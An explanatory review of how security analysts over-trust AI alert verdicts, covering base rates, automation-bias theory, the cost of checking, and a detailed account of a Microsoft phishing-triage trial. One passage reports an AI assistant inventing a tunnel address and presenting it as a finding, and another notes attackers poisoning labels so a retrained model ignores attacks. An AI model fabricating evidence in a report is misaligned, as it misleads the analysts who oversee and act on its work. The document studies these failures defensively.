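# Overreliance on Opaque AI Security Alerts, and Whether Shared Dashboards and Joint Retrospectives Keep Analysts Critical

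## How security alerts are handled and what over-trusting them means

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and investigates the alerts its tools produce. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. In a process called triage, an analyst decides whether each alert is harmless, needs investigation or shows a real attack. AI systems now do part of this work, so many alerts reach the analyst with a judgement already attached. If the analyst accepts a wrong judgement, an attack can continue unnoticed, or staff can waste a morning investigating a laptop that was never attacked.

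### One alert, from detector to closed ticket

On 6 July 2026 a sensor at a large university registered an encrypted connection from an internal machine to a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that lets outsiders reach a machine with no public address. Such connections begin by sending the hostname unencrypted, and this hostname matched a detection rule for default tunnel addresses, which consist of four common words joined by hyphens. A case followed six minutes later, and *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the ticket. According to the ticket, the traffic might well be legitimate, but a hacking group called BlueAlpha controls infected machines through addresses of this kind, so somebody had to investigate.

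Alerts like this one usually go to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers logs and alerts from across the organisation. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) describes the SIEM as the central tool for triage. A tier 1 analyst takes the alert first. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual division of labour, in which tier 2 investigates incidents and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for hidden intruders.

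When tier 1 analysts at this university check an alert by hand, they check reputation services to see whether the outside address is known to be malicious, search the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, find out which device held that internal address at the time, and then find the device's owner. They spend much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next. Banstola and colleagues built an AI assistant, the Companion, to take over this copying. It is a language model that uses a fixed set of read-only tools to run the lookups, then drafts a report with a verdict, a recommended action and screenshots of what it found. The analyst reads the draft, asks for more if needed, changes whatever seems wrong, and files the closing report. The analyst remains responsible for the decision.

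Human review made a difference for tunnel alerts. In 15 tickets with this same signature, the Companion returned a verdict of "uncertain" and the analysts closed the case as benign. The analysts knew that students at that university run their own devices and that it is not unusual for a student to set up a tunnel, which none of the Companion's tools could have told them.

### Ranking, recommending, closing

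The Companion recommends a verdict and a person decides. An AI can also work earlier, by ranking the queue, or later, by closing alerts without anyone reading them.

Even ranking, which looks like the most modest of these roles, can have much the same effect as a verdict of "benign". Microsoft Defender gives each incident (a bundle of related alerts) a priority score from 0 to 100, and analysts start with the highest scores. If the team runs out of time, nobody reviews the alerts at the bottom.

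Some tools close alerts without an analyst reviewing them. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent classifies alerts as false alarms or real threats, resolves the false alarms itself, and leaves the threats open for a person. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of the emails employees report as suspicious are false alarms, so the agent clears most of that queue. Some research systems learn which alerts to close from analysts' past decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one, AACT, that imitates analysts' past actions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones. If those analysts routinely dismissed some kind of real attack, a system trained this way could learn to dismiss it too.

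A closed alert may get no further review, which makes a wrong closure the most serious mistake in triage. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues measured how often language-model systems make this mistake in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). They replayed a recorded four-day attack and had five common designs investigate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. One recurring fault was treating an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges, with a stricter standard for dismissing an alert than for escalating it. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. That is a large improvement, but 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from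 two kinds of web scanning, and stealthier attacks may be harder to detect.

### Alert volumes and AI adoption

Estimates of daily alert volume vary widely, and most come from companies that sell products for dealing with alerts. A Ponemon Institute survey found that the average organisation receives 4,330 alerts a day and investigates 37% of them, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). Crogl, which sells AI for security operations, commissioned the survey. *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, from another vendor, Prophet Security, reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and a mean close to 1,000. A few very large organisations evidently raise the averages, and respondents may differ in what they count as an alert. An older figure of 4,484 a day still circulates. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) attribute it to a 2023 report by the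 vendor Vectra AI in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*.

Spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would still take nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks, according to SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by TandemTrace.

Adoption figures depend on what counts as using AI. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a sponsored survey of 444 practitioners, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. The Crogl-commissioned survey found AI deployed in 57% of SOCs. In Prophet Security's survey of 250 professionals, summarised by IT-Online (2026), 40% used AI in day-to-day SOC work and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. The gap between 79% and 36% matters most for overreliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing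 Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* quotes SANS on analysts who pick up AI tools by themselves, "often without organizational structure around how they are used, validated, or governed".

### Why a verdict can be opaque

A black-box alert is an alert or verdict whose basis the analyst cannot inspect. The simplest kind is a score with no explanation. In *Cybersecurity With Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen interviews Stephen Schwab, a security researcher who uses "black box" for machine-learning tools whose alerts can seem inexplicable to the people who receive them.

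Sometimes the reasons exist but only the vendor has them. Microsoft lists inputs to its priority score, including severity, the importance of the affected machine and the rarity of the alert type, but introduces the list with "among other things". An analyst can learn from such a list what tends to raise a score but cannot recompute one. Banstola and colleagues found little documentation for vendors' AI assistants in general beyond marketing material.

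Uetz and colleagues tested a method that ranks alerts by open rules, so an analyst can see how each score was calculated. An alert scores higher if its detection rule is severe, if many alerts or many different kinds of alert cluster on the same machine, if its type is rare, and if it does not recur on a regular schedule. Across eight datasets, a randomly chosen true alert outranked a randomly chosen false one about 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when ranking by severity alone.

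Language models are opaque in a less obvious way, because they readily give reasons. In one of the university's tickets, the Companion named a specific tunnel address as suspicious, but the address appeared neither in the alert nor in its tools' output. The model had made it up in the format a reader of the ticket would expect, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

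An explanation can be factually accurate and still may not be the reason the model reached its answer. Conklin and colleagues cite several studies in which the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out often does not match the computation that produced its answer. Marjorie Freedman, a colleague of Schwab's, accepts this but told Cohen that an explanation that "may not exactly be the AI's derivation" can still be what an analyst needs to judge whether the answer is correct. That is a fair defence, but it depends on the analyst having evidence to check the explanation against. If the explanation says that a reputation service flagged an address, the analyst still has to check that claim. A screenshot of the service's page, which the Companion's tools captured and its text-only model could not have drawn, confirms the claim at a glance, though it does not show how much the flag influenced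 the verdict.

### Errors, base rates and reliance

A false positive is a harmless event labelled malicious, and a false negative is the reverse. Security researchers often use a separate term, benign trigger, for cases where a rule correctly matches something that has an innocent explanation. The students' tunnels were benign triggers. The rule matched them correctly, but an AI verdict of "malicious" would still have been a false positive.

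The value of a verdict depends on the base rate, the share of alerts that belong to real attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured it in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, using 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a supercomputing centre with a nine-person SOC. The centre's monitoring produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, some of which an automatic system handled. Only 0.01% of alerts were associated with successful attacks, while 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% came from attacks that failed. The site is unusually open to outside users, so the exact rate will differ elsewhere.

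Take that rate, 100,000 alerts a day, and an imaginary AI that catches 99% of attack alerts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of attack alerts caught and *f* the share of harmless ones flagged, the chance that a "malicious" verdict is right is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

which here comes to about 1%. Ten alerts belong to attacks and the AI flags nearly all of them, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. The "benign" verdicts look entirely different. Only about one in a million is wrong, or one every ten days. An analyst who approved them all unread would almost never have cause for regret, and the rare exception would be an attack.

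Reviewing AI verdicts carefully doesn't help analysts catch attacks that produce no alert. Of 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert records, four were undetectable from the network alerts.

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output when the available evidence would have allowed the person to reject it. An AI error alone does not qualify. The instructions for sorting AI incidents in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise exclude cases where a system erred but no human trusted it too much. Accepting a wrong alert can be overreliance even when the AI's reasoning is hidden, because analysts can often still search the logs.

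Automation bias, the tendency to use an automated judgement in place of one's own search for evidence, is behind many cases of over-trust. The term also covers discounting information that contradicts the machine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates two resulting errors. Commission is following bad advice, as when an analyst cuts off a healthy server on the AI's word. Omission is missing what the aid did not flag, as when an analyst never looks at a compromised server because there was no alert. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because one expects it to work. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), following a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, distinguishes complacency from automation bias but traces both to how people divide their attention.

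People can also under-rely on AI, rejecting it when it is right. The older literature calls this disuse, and frequent false alarms are a common cause. Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine technician whose security display mixes signs of real intrusion with notices about outdated printer firmware, including some that nobody can clear at sea. The technician eventually stops looking at it. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

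| | Analyst accepts the verdict | Analyst rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance, if the available evidence showed the error | Appropriate reliance |

The rate at which analysts agree with an AI doesn't show whether they accept the right verdicts. Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 verdicts right and two analysts each accept 95. One rejects the five errors, while the other accepts all five and rejects five correct verdicts. Distinguishing between them requires knowing the right answers. In live work, this often means placing test alerts with known answers, called seeded cases, among the real ones.

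### The two remedies

A shared dashboard shows the whole team the same alerts, AI verdicts, evidence, human decisions and record of errors. It is supposed to change what an analyst knows when judging an alert. Checking a verdict takes less effort when the evidence is next to it. An analyst can also see from the error record that the AI tends to go wrong on, say, tunnel alerts, even if a colleague on another shift caught those mistakes.

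A joint retrospective is a structured review of past cases that uses both the analysts' accounts and the AI's recorded steps or answers. It gives analysts feedback they don't get in daily work, where someone who wrongly closes an alert may never learn of the mistake. Reopening a sample of closed cases can show the team where it trusted the AI too much or too little, and what to check next time. This depends on good records. The Companion stores every reasoning step, tool call and raw result, so a reviewer can trace a claim back to the query behind it, or find that there was no query.

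Elements of shared dashboards and joint retrospectives already exist in security work, though neither practice has a single traceable origin there. *Survey Perspective* (2025) used mock security operations centre (SOC) dashboards to gather analysts' views on how to present AI-based alerts. Microsoft's triage agent records why an analyst changed a classification, on a page that authorised colleagues can review. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest to a joint proposal. It ties five levels of AI autonomy to human roles and to the trust each task requires, and illustrates this with an AI assistant in a simulated SOC. No known study has tested a shared dashboard and joint retrospectives together in a working SOC.

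## Why analysts stop checking: the theory

Whether a dashboard or a review meeting can keep analysts critical depends on why they stop checking. Some researchers attribute it to a cognitive bias that persists even when the right answer is visible. Others think analysts are reasonably saving effort, since most of the AI's verdicts are right and checking takes time. The workplace may also discourage checking, because an analyst whose manager counts closed tickets has a reason to close them quickly.

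### A bias in how people use machines

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka brought the term automation bias into use in the 1990s, in work on aircraft cockpits. They argued that people use a machine's recommendation as a mental shortcut. With Mark Burdick, they tested the idea in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Volunteers monitored a simulated flight display, some with an aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

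That last result is the best argument that a bias is involved. Looking at another instrument takes almost no effort, so a wish to save effort hardly explains why people ignored it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments that followed. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. That is close to the normal situation of an analyst with one investigation open and forty alerts waiting. The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Automation bias also affected teams, so having a second analyst look at the same wrong verdict is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

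Calling someone complacent requires a standard for how often they should have checked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply one. It calculates the efficiency of each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then compares participants with the most efficient strategy. That strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, as the complacency account would predict. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

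### The price of a check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) borrows a cost-benefit framework from behavioural economics. People compare what they would gain by engaging with a task against what it would cost them, and accept the AI's answer when engaging isn't worth it. In its simplest form, checking a verdict pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the verdict is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* the cost of the check. The left side is the average gain from checking. An analyst who checks always pays *c*, but avoids the loss only if the verdict was wrong and the check exposed it.

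Suppose an AI labels an alert benign, its verdicts on this type of alert are wrong one time in 1,000, and an analyst's time costs $60 an hour. These figures and those below are invented.

| | Evidence next to the verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the verdict is wrong (*p*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance a check reveals the error (*q*) | 80% | 30% |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
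| Average gain from checking (*pqL*) | $40 | $15 |
| Cost of checking (*c*) | $10 (10 minutes) | $25 (25 minutes) |
| Does checking pay? | Yes | No |

The AI is equally accurate in both columns. Opacity raises *c* because the analyst has to rebuild the investigation from the logs. It lowers *q* because the analyst doesn't know which claim to test, and may confirm that an outside address has a clean reputation when the AI's mistake was about the internal machine. Checking is worthwhile once more than one verdict in 4,000 is wrong if the analyst can see the evidence, but only once more than one in 600 is wrong if the analyst sees the verdict alone.

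The simple inequality leaves out the harm done when an analyst investigates a correct verdict and wrongly overturns it. If *r* is the chance of this mistake and *M* is its cost, the average gain from a check falls to *pqL* − (1 − *p*)*rM*. With *r* at 1% and *M* at $500, the $40 in the table becomes about $35. The correction is small here, but it grows quickly for analysts who distrust the AI on principle, because nearly all the verdicts they overturn will be right.

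Analysts' own blind spots also limit what checking can achieve. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US review written with military teams in mind, cites research by Erin Chiou and John Lee on cases where a person and a machine tend to succeed and fail together. In such cases, adjusting trust to the machine's ability makes no difference to performance. In a SOC, an analyst who would also have missed a stealthy attack adds little by checking, however carefully, so *q* in the inequality is close to zero.

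The strongest case for the effort account comes from the base rates in the previous section. In that example, about one "benign" verdict in a million was wrong. At $10 a check and an 80% chance of finding the error, reviewing every verdict would pay only if each missed attack cost more than $12.5 million. Nobody should expect analysts to do that, and they have other uses for the time. In SANS Institute's 2025 survey, two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts. Chiou and Lee argue that relying on an AI can make sense even where it performs worse than a person would, if that frees the person for something more important.

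So an analyst can follow a sensible policy and still over-rely on the AI in the rare case where its verdict is wrong. The policy is at fault only if the analyst has misjudged one of the quantities, most likely *p*, which the alert doesn't show. An average error rate is not an adequate substitute, because an AI that is nearly perfect on email may be poor on tunnel connections.

People do not make this calculation for each ticket. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes a looser version, in which people with limited time and mental capacity default to the model's output when a task demands more than they can process. It also notes that overreliance is usually unintentional. This brings the effort and bias explanations closer together, because a habit that usually saves effort can persist even when checking would be easy and worthwhile.

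### What the workplace rewards

The inequality assumes that the person who does the check also benefits from it. In a SOC, the analyst spends the ten minutes, but the organisation suffers the loss if an attack is missed. Using the figures in the first column of the table, suppose an analyst is so conscientious that any mistake traced back to them would feel like losing the full $50,000. If the SOC traces only one wrong closure in ten, the analyst's average gain from a check is $4, against a cost of $10. The analyst would therefore skip a check that the organisation wants, even with no bias and an accurate idea of the AI's error rate.

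Targets can widen this gap. Securonix's *The Evolution of Cybersecurity Automation and AI Adoption* calls mean time to detect and mean time to respond the "gold-standard" measures for automation and AI in security operations. Securonix sells security software, so it has an interest in measures that automation improves. Both averages are poor guides to careful triage because they omit attacks that nobody recognises, which have no detection or response time. An analyst who wrongly closes a difficult alert in thirty seconds may make the team's figures look better. *Human Performance Measures for Cybersecurity Operations Centers* warns more generally that judging analysts on task performance alone can miss how thorough they are. Some SOCs assess the quality of analysis and reports, which should weaken the pressure to close alerts quickly.

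Organisations also teach people how much to defer to automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two US air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. CSET concludes that training, procedures and doctrine can build automation bias into an organisation. If operators have learned to trust the system unless there is clear reason not to, they are following their training. A SOC teaches analysts to defer in a similar way if they must write a justification for overruling the AI but can agree with one click.

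Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because laboratory volunteers over-trust automation even when they have no tickets to close and no manager. The claim that closing targets make analysts check less is also still mostly untested. A convincing test would give similar analysts the same AI but different closing targets, then count how many of the AI's wrong verdicts each group accepted.

### How experience teaches too much trust

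Analysts judge how often the AI is wrong largely from past cases, and false positives and false negatives leave very different evidence.

If the AI wrongly calls a student's laptop compromised, the analyst investigates, finds the student's own tunnel and closes the case as harmless. The analyst has seen the AI make a mistake, and the ticket records it. But if the AI wrongly calls an attacker's tunnel harmless and the analyst accepts the verdict, they close the ticket without investigating and see no evidence of the mistake. Unless the attacker later does something conspicuous, the case looks exactly like the thousands in which the AI was right, and the analyst remembers it, if at all, as another correct verdict.

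Over time, the analyst learns to doubt the AI's alarms and to trust its "benign" verdicts more than they deserve. The effect also feeds itself. Let *s* be the share of "benign" verdicts that analysts check, *q* the chance that a check exposes an error, and *d* the chance that an unchecked error surfaces some other way, such as a customer complaint. The share of wrong "benign" verdicts that ever comes to light is then

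*sq* + (1 − *s*)*d*

With invented values of 80% for *q* and 5% for *d*, a team that checks half its "benign" verdicts learns of 42.5% of the errors. If the team grows more confident and checks one in twenty, it learns of less than 9%. The AI's error rate then appears to have fallen nearly fivefold, although it has not changed, and this gives the team a reason to check even less. A team could correct for this by counting errors only among the cases it checked at random, but few people keep such a tally in their heads.

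An AI that learns from analysts' past decisions can also receive bad feedback. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a conceptual paper with no new experiments, warns that analysts may have labelled only the obvious incidents. Attackers could corrupt the labels by staging activity that analysts will mark as benign, so that the retrained model later ignores similar activity.

A long run of correct verdicts therefore matters in itself. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues designed an experiment around the first failure after repeated exposure to automation that worked. They separated wrong advice, which brings out automation bias, from missing advice, which brings out complacency. SOC analysts can face either kind of failure after months of uneventful shifts. However, according to *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven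 Cyber Defenses*, researchers have rarely examined systematically how analysts' trust changes during real investigations.

### Rare attacks are harder to see

Even people who do look miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. People who seldom find a target tend to stop searching sooner and to need more evidence before they report one.

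Something similar happens with security threats. In Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking the Human* (2018), participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. These figures don't carry over directly to alert triage, which involves more than spotting a suspicious message, but 1% is a hundred times the rate of successful attacks that Yang and colleagues measured among real alerts.

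In the inequality, a low *p* directly reduces the gain from checking. It may also lower *q* through the prevalence effect, because an analyst who expects to find nothing searches less well. When AI triage removes obviously harmless alerts, attacks become more common among those left for people, which should help analysts stay attentive. But attacks become even rarer among the alerts the AI has called benign. If one in a million of these were a missed attack, an analyst who reviewed 1,000 a day would encounter one about every 1,000 working days. Seeded cases give analysts more threats to find, just as airport security inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-ray stream to counter a similar problem.

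### Tilbury and Flowerday's guidelines for SOCs

Most of the theory comes from aviation and laboratory work. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) applied it to SOCs in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a scoping review (a broad survey of existing research) that analysed 48 of the 599 articles found in four databases. The articles mostly described automation for detecting and responding to attacks. AI was increasingly prominent, but there was still clear support for keeping a person involved.

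They drew ten functional requirements for SOC automation from these articles, covering what a tool should do, and six non-functional ones, covering how it should behave. Several apply directly to opaque verdicts. A tool should explain why an alert is malicious and, separately, how the tool reaches its decisions. It should disclose both its past reliability and its confidence in its current recommendation. These are easy to confuse, but an AI can be 99% confident about a kind of alert it usually gets wrong. The tool should also list the options it rejected.

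Pushing for fewer false alarms can increase the danger of wrong closures. Tilbury and Flowerday want tools to compete on low false-positive rates, since analysts already have too many alerts, but they also insist that a SOC cannot tolerate missed attacks. A better detector can improve on both counts. However, the easy way to cut false alarms is to raise the alert threshold, which lets more attacks pass as harmless.

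The four success factors often linked with this review come from a separate paper. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, propose:

1. task-based automation
2. process-based automation
3. appraisal of the automation's performance
4. training analysts in the automated systems.

A companion paper, *Humans and Automation*, recommends using these factors to decide when and how far to automate a response. It advises more automation for well-defined processes and less severe threats, and human control where a process is ambiguous.

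The four factors and the review's requirements are all proposals. The requirements come from thematic analysis, which sorts a literature by its recurring topics. This method can show what researchers recommend, but not whether analysts catch more errors with a tool that meets the requirements.

Training has some experimental support from outside security, though it depends on the kind of training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 24 people in a simulated control room and let some of them experience the aid's failures while learning to use it. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though not always enough. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's more pessimistic conclusion if people change their behaviour because they experience errors rather than because they are told errors happen. Appraising the AI's performance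 is a sensible response to the feedback problem, since someone has to find the mistakes that go unnoticed in daily work. The case for choosing what to automate by task and process rests mainly on reasoning about where automation is reliable.

Analysts may not want the partnership these guidelines describe. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts, who favoured either fully human or fully automated handling, with little desire for anything in between. One possible reason, based on the effort account, is that properly reviewing an AI's verdict can take nearly as long as investigating the alert, and the reviewer still carries the responsibility.

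### What each account predicts about remedies

If checking takes too much effort, evidence that is easier to use should help. A dashboard that puts the relevant log entry next to the verdict lowers *c* and raises *q*, and a record of past errors by alert type gives analysts a better estimate of *p*. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that explanations often failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because using them took about as much effort as doing the task unaided. A dashboard with six panels to read could fail for the same reason.

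If the bias is strong, making evidence easier to check would help less, since an analyst might pass over a contradicting log entry just as the volunteers passed over their instruments. Changing the order of work looks more promising, for instance by having analysts record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A shared display would not protect analysts by itself, because a wrong verdict shown to everyone at once can mislead the whole team.

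If incentives are the main cause, a new display probably won't be enough, because analysts would have better evidence but still no reason to look at it. Managers would have to count careful checking as work and give analysts time for retrospectives during the shift. They would also have to avoid punishing mistakes that retrospectives uncover, or analysts would learn not to bring up doubtful cases.

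Missing feedback is the most direct reason to hold retrospectives, but whether they help depends on which cases the team reviews. A meeting about known incidents covers only errors that have already come to light. To find other errors, the team has to reopen a random sample of closed alerts that nobody suspected. Real attacks are so rare that the team will usually need seeded test cases as well.

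A SOC could test these differing predictions by giving half its shifts one-click access to the evidence, independently suspending closing targets for half, and planting wrong verdicts in all of them. If easier access raises the number of errors caught with or without targets, the effort of checking was a real obstacle. If it helps only where targets are suspended, the targets were keeping analysts from checking. If analysts open the evidence, have time to read it and still accept the wrong verdict, a bias becomes the more likely explanation.

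## Controlled experiments with AI verdicts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft experiment in which professional security analysts judged suspicious emails with or without an AI's verdicts, a few of which were deliberately wrong. Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI. False "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference.

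### How the phishing trial worked

The AI was Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which sorts the emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono recruited 167 analysts from outside Microsoft and assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) worked through a queue in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short written rationale. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
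- The "blind" group (59) got its emails in the same order as the aware group, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI had arranged the queue.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 reported by Microsoft employees. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent got all 93 right, which left no mistakes for the analysts to catch, so Bono created some. He made ten false "not malicious" verdicts by reversing the verdicts on malicious emails and attaching rationales that suited harmless emails of the same type. An email impersonating Microsoft 365, for example, got the rationale for a harmless Microsoft 365 message. He also made five false "malicious" verdicts, and made sure that no rationale obviously contradicted its email.

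Each analyst judged 25 emails, including one planted error in each direction.

| Agent's verdict | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong | Place in the aware group's queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4 emails | 1 email | 1 to 5 |
| Not malicious | 19 emails | 1 email | 6 to 25 |

Bono told the aware group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were correct about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% of the time. Both figures matched the queue exactly. An analyst who took the figures literally would have expected one attack among the 20 emails with a "not malicious" verdict.

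Analysts could also check the AI's verdicts, because each email came with a folder containing screenshots, the raw text, a list of links, pictures of the linked pages and safe copies of any attachments. Other analysts usually recognised the attacks from the same material, so many of the wrong acceptances probably meet the definition of overreliance.

### What the wrong verdicts did

| Email and agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Aware group | Control group | *p* |
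|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, agent right | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, agent wrong | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Malicious, agent wrong | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how analysts handled the same kinds of email unaided. Its 17% miss rate in the last row is a reasonable baseline. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), which used different emails, 30 unaided participants missed 25.3% of the phishing, which is still far below 46%.

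Each analyst saw only one false "not malicious" verdict, so the main result is based on roughly 26 of 56 analysts missing the attack, compared with 9 of 52. Those counts give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 12 to 46 percentage points, which makes the effect very unlikely to be due to chance but leaves its size uncertain.

Bono's conclusion that analysts do not rubber-stamp false "malicious" verdicts has support, but the trial can't rule out a substantial effect here too. The aware group overturned nearly half of the false alarms and spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. However, the same calculation gives an interval for the effect from about −13 to +24 points.

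The difference may arise because a "malicious" verdict gives an analyst something to investigate, while a "not malicious" verdict gives them a reason to move on. The lack of feedback on wrong "benign" verdicts, discussed in the previous section, can't be the whole explanation, since the participants were new to the agent. However, they had been told that its "not malicious" verdicts were more reliable than its "malicious" ones.

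Deferring to the agent also helped analysts avoid false alarms. Analysts without AI called 35% of the ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% in the aware group. Over a 25-email queue, the aware group would raise about four fewer false alarms and miss about 0.3 more attacks.

The order of the queue may account for part of the effect. The agent had moved the other malicious emails to the front of the aware group's queue, which left the wrongly cleared attack among 19 harmless emails. The control group's attacks were scattered through the queue. With attacks so rare in that part of the queue, some aware analysts might have missed this one even without a verdict. The blind group, which had the same order but no verdicts, would be the right comparison, but Bono reports the miss rates on planted errors only for the aware and control groups.

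### Should anyone review "benign" verdicts?

Bono argues that the trial supports letting the agent close the emails it classifies as harmless, as Microsoft's product does. Analysts tend to agree with a "not malicious" verdict even when it is wrong, so in his view having them review these emails takes a lot of time and adds "minimal" protection.

That argument can be tested with the trial's rates. Suppose the agent has called 1,000 emails harmless and is wrong about 50 of them, the same proportion as in the trial.

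| | Attacks missed, out of 50 | Harmless emails called malicious, out of 950 | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts review without AI | 8 or 9 | about 330 | about 40 hours |
| Analysts review and see the verdict | 23 | about 130 | about 30 hours |
| Nobody reviews | 50 | 0 | none |

The hours assume that Bono mislabels minutes as seconds. Bono gives the average time on a harmless email as 1.8 seconds for the aware group and 2.4 seconds for the control group, but nobody could open a folder of evidence and judge an email that fast. In minutes, these averages put a 25-email queue at a believable 50 to 57 minutes.

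Analysts who see the verdict miss 23 attacks but catch the other 27, with a little over an hour of work for each one caught. That benefit is more than minimal. Bono compares these analysts with more vigilant ones, but the alternative he recommends is no review at all.

The false alarms are a better reason not to review, because someone has to follow up the 130 harmless emails that analysts would now call malicious. Leaving review time aside, reviewing with the verdict visible is worthwhile if a missed attack is more than about five times as harmful as a false alarm. The trial's scoring treated it as four times as harmful, which makes it slightly better to let the agent close everything. If the ratio is above about 14, it is best for analysts to review without seeing the verdict. Most SOCs would probably put it above 14, since a false alarm usually wastes a few minutes and a successful phishing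 email can give an attacker control of an employee's account.

The answer also depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong. If only one "not malicious" verdict in 1,000 were false, analysts would catch about half an attack on average in the same 30 hours, or one attack for every 56 hours. With an agent that accurate, Bono's advice to leave these emails alone looks sensible under the checking inequality from the previous section.

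The real agent caught all 11 malicious emails in the sample, but with so few emails, its true miss rate could still be as high as 24%. Bono also writes that Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples come close to 80% precision (the share of "malicious" verdicts that are right) and 80% recall (the share of attacks caught). With those figures, and 12% of reported emails malicious as in the sample, about 27 in every 1,000 "not malicious" verdicts would be wrong. Reviewing all the "not malicious" verdicts would take around two hours per attack caught. Some organisations might still decide against the review, but they should know how much time it would take.

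The trial gives some support to having analysts record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Analysts without the AI's verdict missed far fewer attacks, though they raised more false alarms. Showing them the verdict afterwards might remove some of those false alarms, but Bono did not test this.

### The productivity gains

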